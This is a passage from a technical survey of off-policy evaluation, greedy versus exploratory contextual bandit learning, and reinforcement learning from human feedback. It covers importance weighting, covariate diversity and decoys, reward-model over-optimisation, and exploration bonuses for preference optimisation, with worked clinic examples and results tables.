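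In most problems, the ratio of the two policies' visits to each state is unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition, which requires that the share of time the target policy spends in a state equal the flow into that state from all states. They look for state weights that satisfy this condition on the logged transitions, using a second function to find violations.

This method makes stronger assumptions than Jiang and Li's. The recorded state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next, and the logging policy must visit every relevant state. The family of functions must also be rich enough to represent the ratio and detect violations. If a clinic's records leave out a drug a patient took last month, two different situations will look like the same state, and the estimate can be wrong however much data there is. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in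 Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) added a value model to the method, so the estimate is accurate if either the state ratio or the value model is accurate.

### Many possible actions

Weights also become very large when one decision has many possible outcomes. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, published a log of more than 103 million advertisements from the company Criteo. Each was a banner showing one to six products, which the system drew at random with recorded probabilities.

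The researchers included a test with a known answer. If the propensities are right and every banner had some chance of being shown, the average importance weight must be close to 1 for any target policy. The table shows the result, with 99% confidence intervals, for a policy that picks products uniformly at random.

| Products in the banner | Average of 1/propensity | Average weight (should be 1) |
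|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 2 | 329 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | 18,700 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.3 million | 0.88 ± 0.39 |
| 5 | 26 million | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.5 billion | 0.51 ± 0.07 |

Five of the six intervals exclude the correct answer, and the one for six products misses it by a wide margin, despite 14 million logged banners. We would expect this from the example of the rare complication, because the rows with the largest weights are mostly absent, which also makes the calculated error too small. Self-normalising didn't solve the problem. For five products, plain weighting estimated 59 clicks per 10,000 banners for the random policy and self-normalising estimated 157, while the logging policy actually received 126. Lefortier and colleagues restricted their comparison of learning methods to banners with one product.

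In 2022, Saito and Joachims proposed weighting by features that actions share. Suppose a service has 1,000 films in ten genres of 100 films each, its logging policy picks films at random, and the target policy always shows one particular comedy. Under ordinary weighting, only one row in 1,000 counts, with a weight of 1,000. If the genre is all that matters to viewers, the estimator can use every row that shows a comedy, which is a tenth of the log, with a weight of 10. It can also evaluate a film that the service has never shown.

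The estimate is unbiased only if an action affects the reward entirely through the recorded features. If viewers like this comedy 50% of the time and the average comedy 30% of the time, the estimate will be about 0.3 rather than 0.5. More detailed features reduce this bias but make the weights larger again. A developer may reasonably accept some bias, since an unbiased estimate with a weight of 1,000 can be further from the truth.

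*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), the newest comparison found, tested an estimator that bases each row's weight on its outcome instead of its action. In three settings with synthetic data, it had lower error than plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator, with or without self-normalisation. Self-normalising helped in some cases where the weights were very large, made no real difference in others and slightly increased the error in one. The evidence for the new estimator is limited because its developers ran the tests on data they had generated. The mixed result for self-normalisation is more credible because it agrees with the earlier work.

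### Logs from a learner that was adapting

If the logging policy was updated as data came in, weighting by the recorded propensities still gives an unbiased estimate, but ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong. Suppose a clinic gives treatment A to half of its first 500 patients and treatment B to the other half. It then gives the treatment that looks better to 98% of the next 500 and the other to 2%. If chance makes B look worse in the first half, each later B patient has a weight of 50, compared with about 1 if chance makes B look better.

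Estimates of B that start too low are therefore much noisier than those that start too high. Ordinary confidence intervals are designed for normally distributed errors, but these errors are skewed. If the two treatments are equally good, a longer trial of the same design doesn't help, because it is still random which one looks better halfway through.

In 2021, Hadad and colleagues proposed a solution that takes a weighted average of the patients' doubly robust scores. One version weights each score by the square root of the propensity and divides the total by the sum of the weights. The variance of a score for treatment B is roughly proportional to 1 divided by B's propensity, so it is 25 times as large at a propensity of 0.02 as at 0.5. The weights at these propensities are 0.14 and 0.71, and squaring them gives a 25-fold difference in the opposite direction, which cancels the difference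 in variance. Each patient then adds about the same amount of noise whichever treatment looked better at the time, and the errors become approximately normal in large samples. The clinic must still keep exploring, because the method fails if the propensities fall towards zero too quickly.

### Choosing the policy with the highest estimate

A developer usually wants to use the log to find a good policy, but choosing the one with the highest estimate favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high.

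Suppose the clinic has also tried a treatment C, with a true success rate of 40%, on five patients. There is about a 9% chance that at least four of them recover. If the log contains 20 such treatments, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 84%. The clinic would then prefer that treatment to A, whose true success rate is 60%.

A flexible policy can exploit the weights. Suppose a clinic assigns A and B by a fair coin, so 70% of its patients recover. A policy could memorise the log, choosing the recorded treatment for every patient who recovered and the other treatment for everyone else. Each recovery then has a weight of 2 and each failure a weight of 0, which gives an estimated success rate of 1.4. Swaminathan and Joachims call this error propensity overfitting, because the policy's estimate is inflated by raising the sum of the weights. Self-normalising lowers the estimate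 to 1, which is still a perfect success rate. Testing the policy on patients whose records weren't used to choose it would expose the problem, provided the developer doesn't then use those same patients to pick the best of many policies.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed penalising uncertain estimates during the search itself. In terms of rewards between 0 and 1, the learner chooses the policy that maximises

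$$\hat V_M(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

where V̂_M is the weighted estimate with weights clipped at M, the variance is that of the weighted rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rule comes from a lower bound on value that holds, with high probability, for all the policies under consideration at once.

In an example log, 600 of 1,000 patients recovered with A and four of five recovered with C. The weights are about 1 for the policy of always giving A and 201 for the policy of always giving C. The table shows both policies without clipping and with λ = 1.

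| Policy | Estimate | Penalty | Estimate minus penalty | Estimate plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Always C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The penalty changes the choice from C to A, but only because it is large enough. With λ = 0.5, C would still be ahead, 0.60 to 0.59.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested the penalised method on four datasets where each item could have several labels, using a classifier trained on 5% of the data to simulate the log. The method made fewer errors than plain weighting on all four. The improvement ranged from almost nothing (0.918 wrong labels per item instead of 0.921) to 22% (2.197 instead of 2.808). A classifier trained with full feedback did far better, with 0.222 and 1.189 wrong labels per item on the same two datasets. When they made the logging policy almost deterministic, the penalised method only matched that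 policy's best guesses.

A larger test used 21 million banners from the Criteo log, each showing one product. Lefortier and colleagues trained policies on a third of them, used another third to choose settings, and estimated the policies' click rates on the rest.

| Policy | Estimated clicks per 10,000 banners, with 99% interval |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 ± 2.1 |
| Logging policy | 53.5 ± 0.2 |
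| Trained with a reward model alone | 48.4 ± 3.3 |
| Trained by weighting | 54.1 ± 2.5 |
| Trained by the doubly robust method | 57.4 ± 14.0 |
| Trained with the variance penalty | 58.0 ± 3.4 |

Only the policy trained with the variance penalty has an interval entirely above the logging policy's. The doubly robust policy's estimate is nearly as high, but its interval is so wide that the policy may be worse than random choice. The results favour the variance penalty, but they don't settle which method is best, because the researchers did little tuning and all the figures are off-policy estimates.

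### Pessimism and optimism

Ranking actions or policies by a cautious lower estimate is called pessimism. It became a standard approach in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner must find a policy for a sequence of decisions from a fixed log. One overestimate can affect many of these decisions because the learner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action in the next state. If that state has ten actions and the log barely covers most of them, the one that looks best is often the one with the largest positive error. That error then becomes part of the estimate for the previous state, where picking the highest estimate can add another error. If each step adds 0.1, the estimate for a sequence of 20 steps is too high by 2.

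A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty at every step, or trains its value function to give low values to actions outside the log. Jin, Yang and Wang proved in 2021 that, if the penalties are at least as large as the true errors, the loss depends on how well the log covers the best policy. It doesn't matter if the log contains almost no data on bad policies, because the penalty keeps the learner away from them. Without the penalty, the learner would need good coverage of every policy it might mistake for a good one.

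Upper confidence bounds add the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. In the table for A and C, an optimistic learner therefore chooses C, at 1.20 to 0.62. This is sensible if the learner can keep treating patients. If C really succeeds only 40% of the time, 20 more patients would bring its average down to about 0.48, with about four fewer successes than A would have given. If C is actually as good as B, the learner gains 0.2 successes per patient over A from then on. A clinic that must choose one treatment from the log and keep it cannot correct a mistake this way, so wrongly choosing C means 0.2 fewer successes per patient indefinitely.

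When a learner can collect new data, pessimism can leave it stuck on a low estimate, as greed can. Even with a fixed log, caution isn't always best. Four recoveries in five is exactly the record to expect from a treatment as good as B, yet a pessimistic clinic would choose A. Xiao and colleagues proved in 2021 that when a learner chooses one action from a fixed log, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rankings all have worst-case losses of the same order. They argue for pessimism because it does well when the log allows an accurate estimate of the best action's value. That condition is plausible for many commercial systems, which already avoid actions with poor results, but much less so for a log gathered by a policy that never tried the best action enough to judge it.

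A developer who can run a few new trials can use them only for the actions missing from the log. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach and relies on the log for the other actions. A clinic with a million records of A and none of B would use its new trials to test B.

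## When learners can do without deliberate exploration, from 2017

A clinic that can run new trials may still prefer not to. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, point out that it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that looks best, and that an advertiser who tries an unsuitable advertisement may lose the customer permanently. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, add that exploring may be unfair, because the current user bears the risk and later users get most of the benefit. Exploring also makes a system harder to build. Sometimes nobody can explore. An online shop can't force its customers to try a new product, and if they all read the reviews and buy whatever looks best, the customers as a group are a greedy learner.

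Greedy learning can fail, as it did in the 12% of clinics that gave up on B after one failure. But since 2017 researchers have learned a good deal about when it succeeds.

### Variety among the people served

Suppose a clinic treats patients for a hormone imbalance. Half have too little of the hormone and half have too much. On average, drug A lowers the level by 0.5 units and drug B raises it by 0.5. The reward is how far the level moves towards normal, so B's average reward is 0.5 in the low group and −0.5 in the high group, and A's are the reverse. The clinic knows that each drug has the same effect on the hormone in both groups, but doesn't know what that effect is.

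After a few misleading results, the clinic estimates that A raises the level by 0.3 and that B lowers it by 0.2. A greedy clinic then gives A to the low group and B to the high group, which is wrong for every patient. But half the patients now take each drug, and their results move the estimate for A down towards −0.5 and the estimate for B up towards 0.5. Once the estimates cross, the clinic swaps the drugs and everyone gets the right one.

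A greedy learner can underestimate an action forever, but here underestimating an action for one group means overestimating it for the other. The clinic underestimated B for the low group, so it also overestimated B for the high group, gave them B and discovered its error.

Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. They describe each person by a list of numbers X and assume that the reward of each action is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, with separate unknown weights for each action. Covariate diversity requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

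$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\right]\right)\ge\lambda_0$$

The vector u stands for the difference between the estimated weights of the two actions, so the indicator 1{·} selects the people a greedy learner would give the first action. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much those people vary in the direction where they vary least. The condition means that, however wrong the estimates are, each action goes to a group of people varied enough for the learner to estimate all of that action's weights. In the hormone clinic, X is +1 for the low group and −1 for the high group. Any nonzero u puts one group on each side, so λ₀ is 1/2.

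Bastani and colleagues proved that with two actions, linear rewards and covariate diversity, a greedy learner's expected regret is at most a constant times ln T, and that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. They first show that each action gets at least a fixed share of the people, then that the information about each action's weights grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the estimates converge and mistakes become rare. They also assume that people arrive independently from a fixed population, and that the two actions are almost equally good for only a few of them. The constant grows as 1/λ₀², so halving the diversity λ₀ quadruples the bound. A similar result holds for success-or-failure rewards that follow a logistic model.

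Having different kinds of patient is not enough to make deliberate exploration unnecessary. In the earlier example of mild and severe cases, B was better for both groups, but a clinic that underestimated B for both would never try it. A model of those cases needs a constant term for each treatment, which is the part of the success rate that is the same for everyone. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that any constant term violates covariate diversity. This is a serious restriction, since most regression models have one.

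The limit to two actions also matters. Suppose the hormone clinic has a third drug, C, which raises the level by 1 and would be best for the low group, but the clinic estimates C's effect at 0. The clinic gives the low group B, the drug with the highest estimate, and the high group A, the drug with the lowest. Nobody gets C, because its estimate lies in between. Language models also receive varied prompts, but each prompt has far more than two possible responses.

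### Exploring only when greedy learning fails

Greedy learning may still find the best policy without covariate diversity or with more than two actions. Bastani and colleagues derived a lower bound on the probability that it does. The bound is higher with less noise, fewer actions, more initial trials, and wider gaps between good and bad actions.

Their Greedy-First algorithm uses this. It begins greedily, and after t₀ rounds it starts checking the data on each action. If the smallest eigenvalue for any action, now computed as a sum over the people who received it, falls below λ₀t/4 at round t, the algorithm switches permanently to a method with forced exploration. In the hormone clinic, the eigenvalue for each drug is the number of patients who have taken it. After 400 patients, the algorithm would switch if either drug had gone to fewer than 50 of them. Developers rarely know λ₀, so Bastani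 and colleagues suggest estimating it from the first t₀ rounds.

Greedy-First keeps regret logarithmic with or without covariate diversity, under standard assumptions. With two actions and covariate diversity, it is very unlikely to switch if t₀ is large enough. However, it doesn't distinguish between an action that has few trials because of bad luck and one that has few because it is bad. If one action is worse for everybody, as A is in the original clinic, any good learner will stop taking it, so Greedy-First will eventually switch. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker could drop the action at that point instead.

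In simulations of 1,000 random two-action problems, each run for 10,000 rounds, greedy learning had the lowest regret when covariate diversity held, and Greedy-First never switched. Adding a constant term made the greedy learner's average regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Greedy-First did best in this case, though it switched in only 69 of the 1,000 problems, or 139 in a version that gave the competing algorithms less accurate information. The greedy learner's high average came from a minority of runs with very high regret.

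Bastani and colleagues also tried four medical datasets. Greedy learning and Greedy-First did best on two of them, and greedy learning got stuck on a third. In the fourth, the task was to choose a low, medium or high dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Greedy learning had the lowest regret, but it never gave anyone the high dose. Very few patients needed it, so ignoring them added less regret over the length of the dataset than learning to identify them would have. Regret was calculated as if every wrong dose were equally bad. Bastani and colleagues note that greedy learning would do poorly if mistakes with high-dose patients counted for more. A method that spares most patients from experiments can therefore leave a small group permanently on the wrong treatment.

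### A comparison on more than 500 datasets

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) ran the largest test of greedy learning, on 533 datasets. Like Dudík and colleagues, they hid the result or cost of every label except the chosen one. All the algorithms used linear models.

The table compares greedy learning with four methods that explore. RegCB uses confidence bounds. Cover-NU trains several policies to differ from one another and randomises among their choices. Bagging approximates Thompson sampling by training policies on resampled data. Epsilon-greedy was described earlier. Each entry is the number of datasets on which greedy learning did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

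| Greedy learning against | Right = −1, wrong = 0 | Right = 0, wrong = 1 | Right = −1, wrong = 0, tuned | Right = 0, wrong = 1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 | −124 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 | −150 |
| Bagging | +50 | +36 | −22 | −75 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 | +5 |

The paper bases its main claim, that greedy learning is a close second to RegCB, on the first column. This column covers 330 datasets that the researchers did not use to choose the algorithms' settings, although they still adjusted the learning rate to each dataset. The second column uses the same datasets but scores a right guess as 0 and a wrong one as 1. Although this change shouldn't matter in principle, it moves greedy learning to third place, possibly because the models start by predicting 0. Under the first scoring, a prediction of 0 means that the guess will be wrong, which is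 usually accurate early on.

For the last two columns, the researchers picked the best settings for each of 530 datasets after seeing the results. In these columns, greedy learning falls behind every method except epsilon-greedy, perhaps because it has fewer settings to adjust. A developer with a live system can't rerun the same users under many settings, so the first two columns are closer to practice.

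Of the 525 datasets with a single correct label, 404 have only two classes, which favours greedy learning. But on the 89 held-back datasets with three or more classes, greedy learning was only slightly behind RegCB and Cover-NU, by 5 and 6 datasets respectively, and was ahead of the other two methods. It did especially well on datasets where a learner with full feedback makes few errors. On the three datasets with graded costs, its average cost was within 0.004 of the best method's.

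Bietti and colleagues suggest that variety in the contexts explains these results, but they did not test this. Random tie-breaking and the noise of updating the model after every example may also have caused some accidental exploration. The researchers shuffled the datasets, so nothing changed over time the way it would in most real systems.

They also tested how well each algorithm's log could be used to evaluate a different policy, by estimating the value of choosing labels at random, which they could calculate exactly. The estimates from epsilon-greedy's logs were good, particularly on larger datasets, while those from greedy learning, RegCB and Cover-NU were poor. A greedy learner's log lacks support for almost any other policy, so a company that avoids exploration loses most of the log's usefulness for later evaluation.

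### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues give an exact condition under which greedy learning succeeds. They assume the learner is given a finite list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. In each round, the learner finds the function on the list that best fits all its data by least squares, and takes the best action under that function.

Suppose the clinic knows that A's success rate is 0.6 and that B's is either 0.8 or 0.4. The true rate is 0.8. If B fails on its first try, the squared error is 0.64 for a rate of 0.8 and 0.16 for a rate of 0.4, so the clinic believes the rate is 0.4 and gives A. A's success rate is 0.6 under both possibilities, so the clinic can't discover its mistake by giving A to more patients.

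The false possibility is a decoy. In general, a decoy is a reward function f_dec on the learner's list whose best action, a_dec, satisfies

$$f_{\mathrm{dec}}(a_{\mathrm{dec}})=f^{*}(a_{\mathrm{dec}})<f^{*}(a^{*})$$

where f* is the true reward function and a* is the truly best action. The learner takes a_dec, receives exactly the reward it expects, and is missing something better.

Suppose instead that the clinic knows one treatment has a success rate of 0.6 and the other 0.8, but not which is which. Then there is no decoy. A clinic that wrongly believes A is better will give it, see about 60% of patients recover instead of 80%, and switch to B. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the true value of any poor action is enough to reveal that it is poor, which is equivalent to having no decoy. They proved that greedy learning has logarithmic regret on self-identifiable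 problems, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the greedy learner starts with one trial of each action, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

To prove the first half, suppose a greedy learner keeps taking a poor action. The action's average observed reward approaches its true value, so eventually any function that gives the action a different value fits the data worse than the true function does. This requires showing that chance errors on the other actions can't outweigh the difference in fit. The best-fitting function must then have the right value for the poor action. By self-identifiability, some other action is better under that function, so the learner stops taking the poor one.

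The second half combines two events. First, the initial trial of every action except a_dec gives a result close to what the decoy predicts. Second, the average reward of a_dec stays close to its true value forever after. Each event has a positive probability, and they are independent because they involve different actions. If both happen, the decoy always fits best, so the learner keeps taking a_dec and never tries another action again.

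Slivkins and colleagues argue that when greedy learning succeeds, little of the success is due to the algorithm itself. When there is no decoy, regret also grows more slowly than the number of rounds under any other algorithm that stops taking an action once the data has established its value and shown it to be poor.

### Where decoys are common

In problems without contexts, Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost every instance of the families they examined, after rounding the possible values to a finite grid. One such family is linear problems, where the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. Suppose an action consists of two settings, each +1 or −1, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. Setting both to +1 is best and earns 0.8, while setting the first to +1 and the second to −1 earns 0.4. If the weights were 0.2 and −0.2, the second combination would be best and would still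 earn 0.4, so these weights are a decoy. Decoys are just as common in Lipschitz problems, where the learner knows only that similar actions have similar rewards, and in problems where the reward is a polynomial function of a single number, such as a dose.

In problems with contexts, there are no decoys when rewards are linear and the contexts vary enough. Even small variations around a single context can be enough. When the contexts leave out some direction, decoys are fairly common. If the learner knows only that similar contexts and actions have similar rewards, almost every instance has a decoy. Greedy learning therefore seems to need both varied contexts and a model with few unknown numbers, so that results for one person allow precise predictions about very different people. The hormone clinic has both as long as it has only two drugs. Once drug C is added, the false belief that C has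 no effect is a decoy.

These results look much worse for greedy learning than the comparison on 533 datasets. One reason is that Slivkins and colleagues ask whether a permanent mistake is possible, not how likely it is. In the clinic that believes B's success rate is 0.8 or 0.4, greedy learning settles on A permanently if B's average ever falls below 0.6. The probability of this is about 43% if the clinic starts with data from one B patient, 9% with ten, and less than 0.1% with fifty. Giving B to fifty patients at the start is itself a form of exploration, unless the records already exist. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that their general lower bound on the probability of a permanent mistake can be extremely small.

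A permanent mistake can also reduce reward only slightly. Suppose the reward of a dose x is 0.8 − (x − 0.6)². The best dose is 0.6, which earns 0.8, and a dose of 0.5 earns 0.79. The function 0.79 − (x − 0.5)² is a decoy, but a learner that keeps using it forever loses only 0.01 a round. In theory this counts as failure, since regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the loss would hardly show on a dataset of a few thousand examples.

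Both sets of proofs assume that the learner's model has the right form, which real datasets don't guarantee. Suppose that each hormone drug moves patients towards the normal level in both groups. A raises the level by 0.2 in the low group and lowers it by 0.4 in the high group, while B raises it by 0.5 in the low group and lowers it by 0.1 in the high group. The clinic still assumes that each drug has a single effect. If it starts by giving A to the low group and B to the high group, it will estimate that A raises the level by 0.2 and that B lowers it by 0.1. These estimates support its initial choice, so every patient gets the less effective drug indefinitely. Greedy-First would not detect this, because each drug goes to half the patients and so passes the algorithm's test.

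## Language models trained on human comparisons, from 2017

Language models now learn from human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developed from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Developers fit a reward model to the judgements collected so far, then train the language model towards the responses that the reward model scores highest. This procedure is greedy in most respects. The responses people judge usually depend on the language model's own random sampling. The procedure uses comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to give either an absolute score (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*).

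### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer starts with a reference model, usually one already fine-tuned on good responses written by people. For each prompt, this model generates two responses and a person picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that response a beats response b on prompt x as

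$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}$$

where r is the reward. Only the difference in reward matters. If it is 0, each response wins half the time. If it is 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to earn a high predicted reward, minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the policy that is best under this objective:

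$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference model and r̂ is the predicted reward. A smaller β lets the model move further.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a short answer, a detailed answer and an answer with a worked example. The table shows how often the model gives each one before and after training with β = 0.5. In the last column, the reward model scores the worked example at −1 instead of 2.

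| Response | True reward | Reference model | Trained, correct scores | Trained, worked example underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0 | 60% | 14.9% | 17.2% |
| Detailed answer | 1 | 39% | 71.5% | 82.7% |
| Worked example | 2 | 1% | 13.6% | 0.04% |

About 2% of random pairs of responses from the reference model include a worked example. After training on the wrong score, this falls to about 0.08%, so the comparisons that would correct the score become 25 times rarer. The clinic that gave up on B had a more extreme version of the same problem.

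Developers can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Developers then train the language model so that these implied rewards predict people's choices.

### What carries over from logged data

Most of these parts have counterparts in off-policy evaluation. The reward model is a direct-method estimate, because it predicts a score for every response nobody judged. The model that generates the responses for comparison plays the role of the logging policy, and it determines which responses the data covers.

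The penalty works like pessimism, because it keeps the trained model close to responses that the reference model gives often, which people have therefore probably judged. But it's a rough substitute, because it depends on the reference model's probabilities and not on the number of judgements. The penalty for a rare kind of response doesn't shrink after people have judged a thousand examples of it.

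The comparison with the clinic fails because people's choices reveal only differences in reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of −5, −4 and −3. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt also leaves the trained policy and the top-ranked response unchanged. However, a developer can't tell from comparisons alone whether the responses to a prompt are all good or all bad.

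Learning from comparisons also changes what exploration requires. The clinic could learn B's value by trying B enough times. But if people compare two unusual responses a thousand times, the developer learns precisely how much better one is than the other, and nothing about whether either is better than the usual response. To learn that, the developer needs comparisons that link one of them to the usual response, either directly or through other responses.

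### Over-optimisation

As training continues, the reward model's score usually keeps rising, but the quality it is supposed to predict can peak and then fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Having people measure it would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They fitted other reward models to its choices, optimised against those and tracked the gold reward. It first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Their formula for reinforcement learning is

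$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it was fitted to. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back where it started at about 55.

Errors on uncovered responses are enough to produce such a curve. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 are of kinds that people have judged. Their true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them exactly. The remaining one is of a kind nobody has judged. Its true reward is −2, but the reward model gives it 5. The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

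| Responses generated | KL divergence | Average score of the one kept | Its average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.75 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

An accuracy test on random responses would hardly reveal this error, but a search for high scores finds it easily. The opposite error would go unnoticed. If the unfamiliar response were really worth 5 and the reward model scored it −2, best-of-N would almost never select it, and there would be no drop in quality to reveal the missed response.

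DPO drops the separate reward model but still suffers from over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula was a good fit for win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

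Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed reward, so comparisons carry no information about responses outside them. The best a learner can do is choose among the responses that people compared. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p suit any given prompt. Since the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, the gain in reward is limited to

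$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and K is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond a K of about ln(pM), further optimisation can't help and may do harm. More data also raises the limit very slowly. With p = 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 37%.

They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three smaller reward models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest reward model and error-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With the same reward model and noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M). The experiments therefore support slow growth but don't settle its exact form. The theory also leaves out generalisation from judgements of one response to similar responses,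 which is what makes reward models useful.

### Online and offline training

A developer can train a language model offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, or online, on new responses that the model generates as it changes. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using the same loss function for both. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model labelled four public datasets. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter language model learned directly from the labelled pairs. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs, then chose between new responses that the language model generated during training.

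Both eventually over-optimised, but online training generally won more often at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the difference in peaks was fairly small on two of them.

The researchers tested whether online training does better because it covers more responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This made the coverage identical, but performance hardly improved on three datasets. On the fourth, from the Chat Arena website, it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs needed to be only roughly in step with the changing model. Pairs of high-quality responses from fully trained online models didn't help much either, but generating pairs close to the language model's starting point did.

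These online runs used no new judgements from the gold model, so their advantage can't come from exploration in the clinic's sense, where a new trial provides information about the action. Online training applies the preference model to the language model's current responses but doesn't correct the preference model's mistakes. The preference model became less accurate as the responses drifted away from its training data, which supports the coverage explanation of over-optimisation. To correct those mistakes, a developer needs new judgements and has to decide which responses to have judged.

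### Optimism about responses

An early proposal was to adapt the optimism of upper confidence bounds. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, added it to iterative DPO, which collects new comparisons between rounds of training. Li and Yan describe the general idea behind this method, known as XPO, and two similar ones, VPO and SELM, as choosing the reward function that maximises

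$$\ell(r,\mathcal D)+\alpha J^{*}(r)$$

Here ℓ measures how well r fits the comparisons, and J* is the highest value any policy could achieve if r were the true reward function. Comparisons determine r only up to an added constant, so J* has to be measured relative to the average reward of some baseline policy. A positive α favors reward functions under which the best policy beats the baseline by more, so the learner tries responses that might be very good.

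In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO did better on chat benchmarks than the same procedure without the bonus, and roughly matched a model trained on four times as much data. Li and Yan showed with two simple examples that a bonus can still lead the learner to comparisons that don't resolve its uncertainty.

In the first, response 0 has a reward of 1 and responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 0, but the learner isn't given these values. The baseline mostly gives response 0. With probability 4/9, the first two samples don't include response 0. The learner then has no data comparing response 0 with the other two, so an optimistic learner estimates that at least one of them is far better. If it draws both next samples from the new policy, as VPO does, it almost always compares responses 1 and 2 with each other, which doesn't correct that estimate. Li and Yan proved that,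 with probability at least 16%, the learner performs badly for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. That is about 11,000 rounds if r_max/β is 10, and about 240 million if it is 20.

Comparing each new response with one from the reference model avoids this problem but can cause another. In the second example, the reference model nearly always gives a terrible response and rarely gives either of two much better ones, one of which is clearly the best. Both beat the terrible response almost every time, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better. This can continue for about as many rounds as the reference model needs to produce one of the good responses. Li and Yan suggest comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their guarantee for this rule avoids the exponential dependence on r_max/β, but it covers only a single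 prompt with a limited number of responses, and they ran no experiments with language models.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on past comparisons. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by 512 numbers derived from the language model's internal activity, and each comparison by the difference ψ between two such lists. The bonus is proportional to

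$$\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$$

where V sums up the differences that earlier comparisons covered. If people have compared responses that differ in a certain way n times, the bonus for another such pair is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

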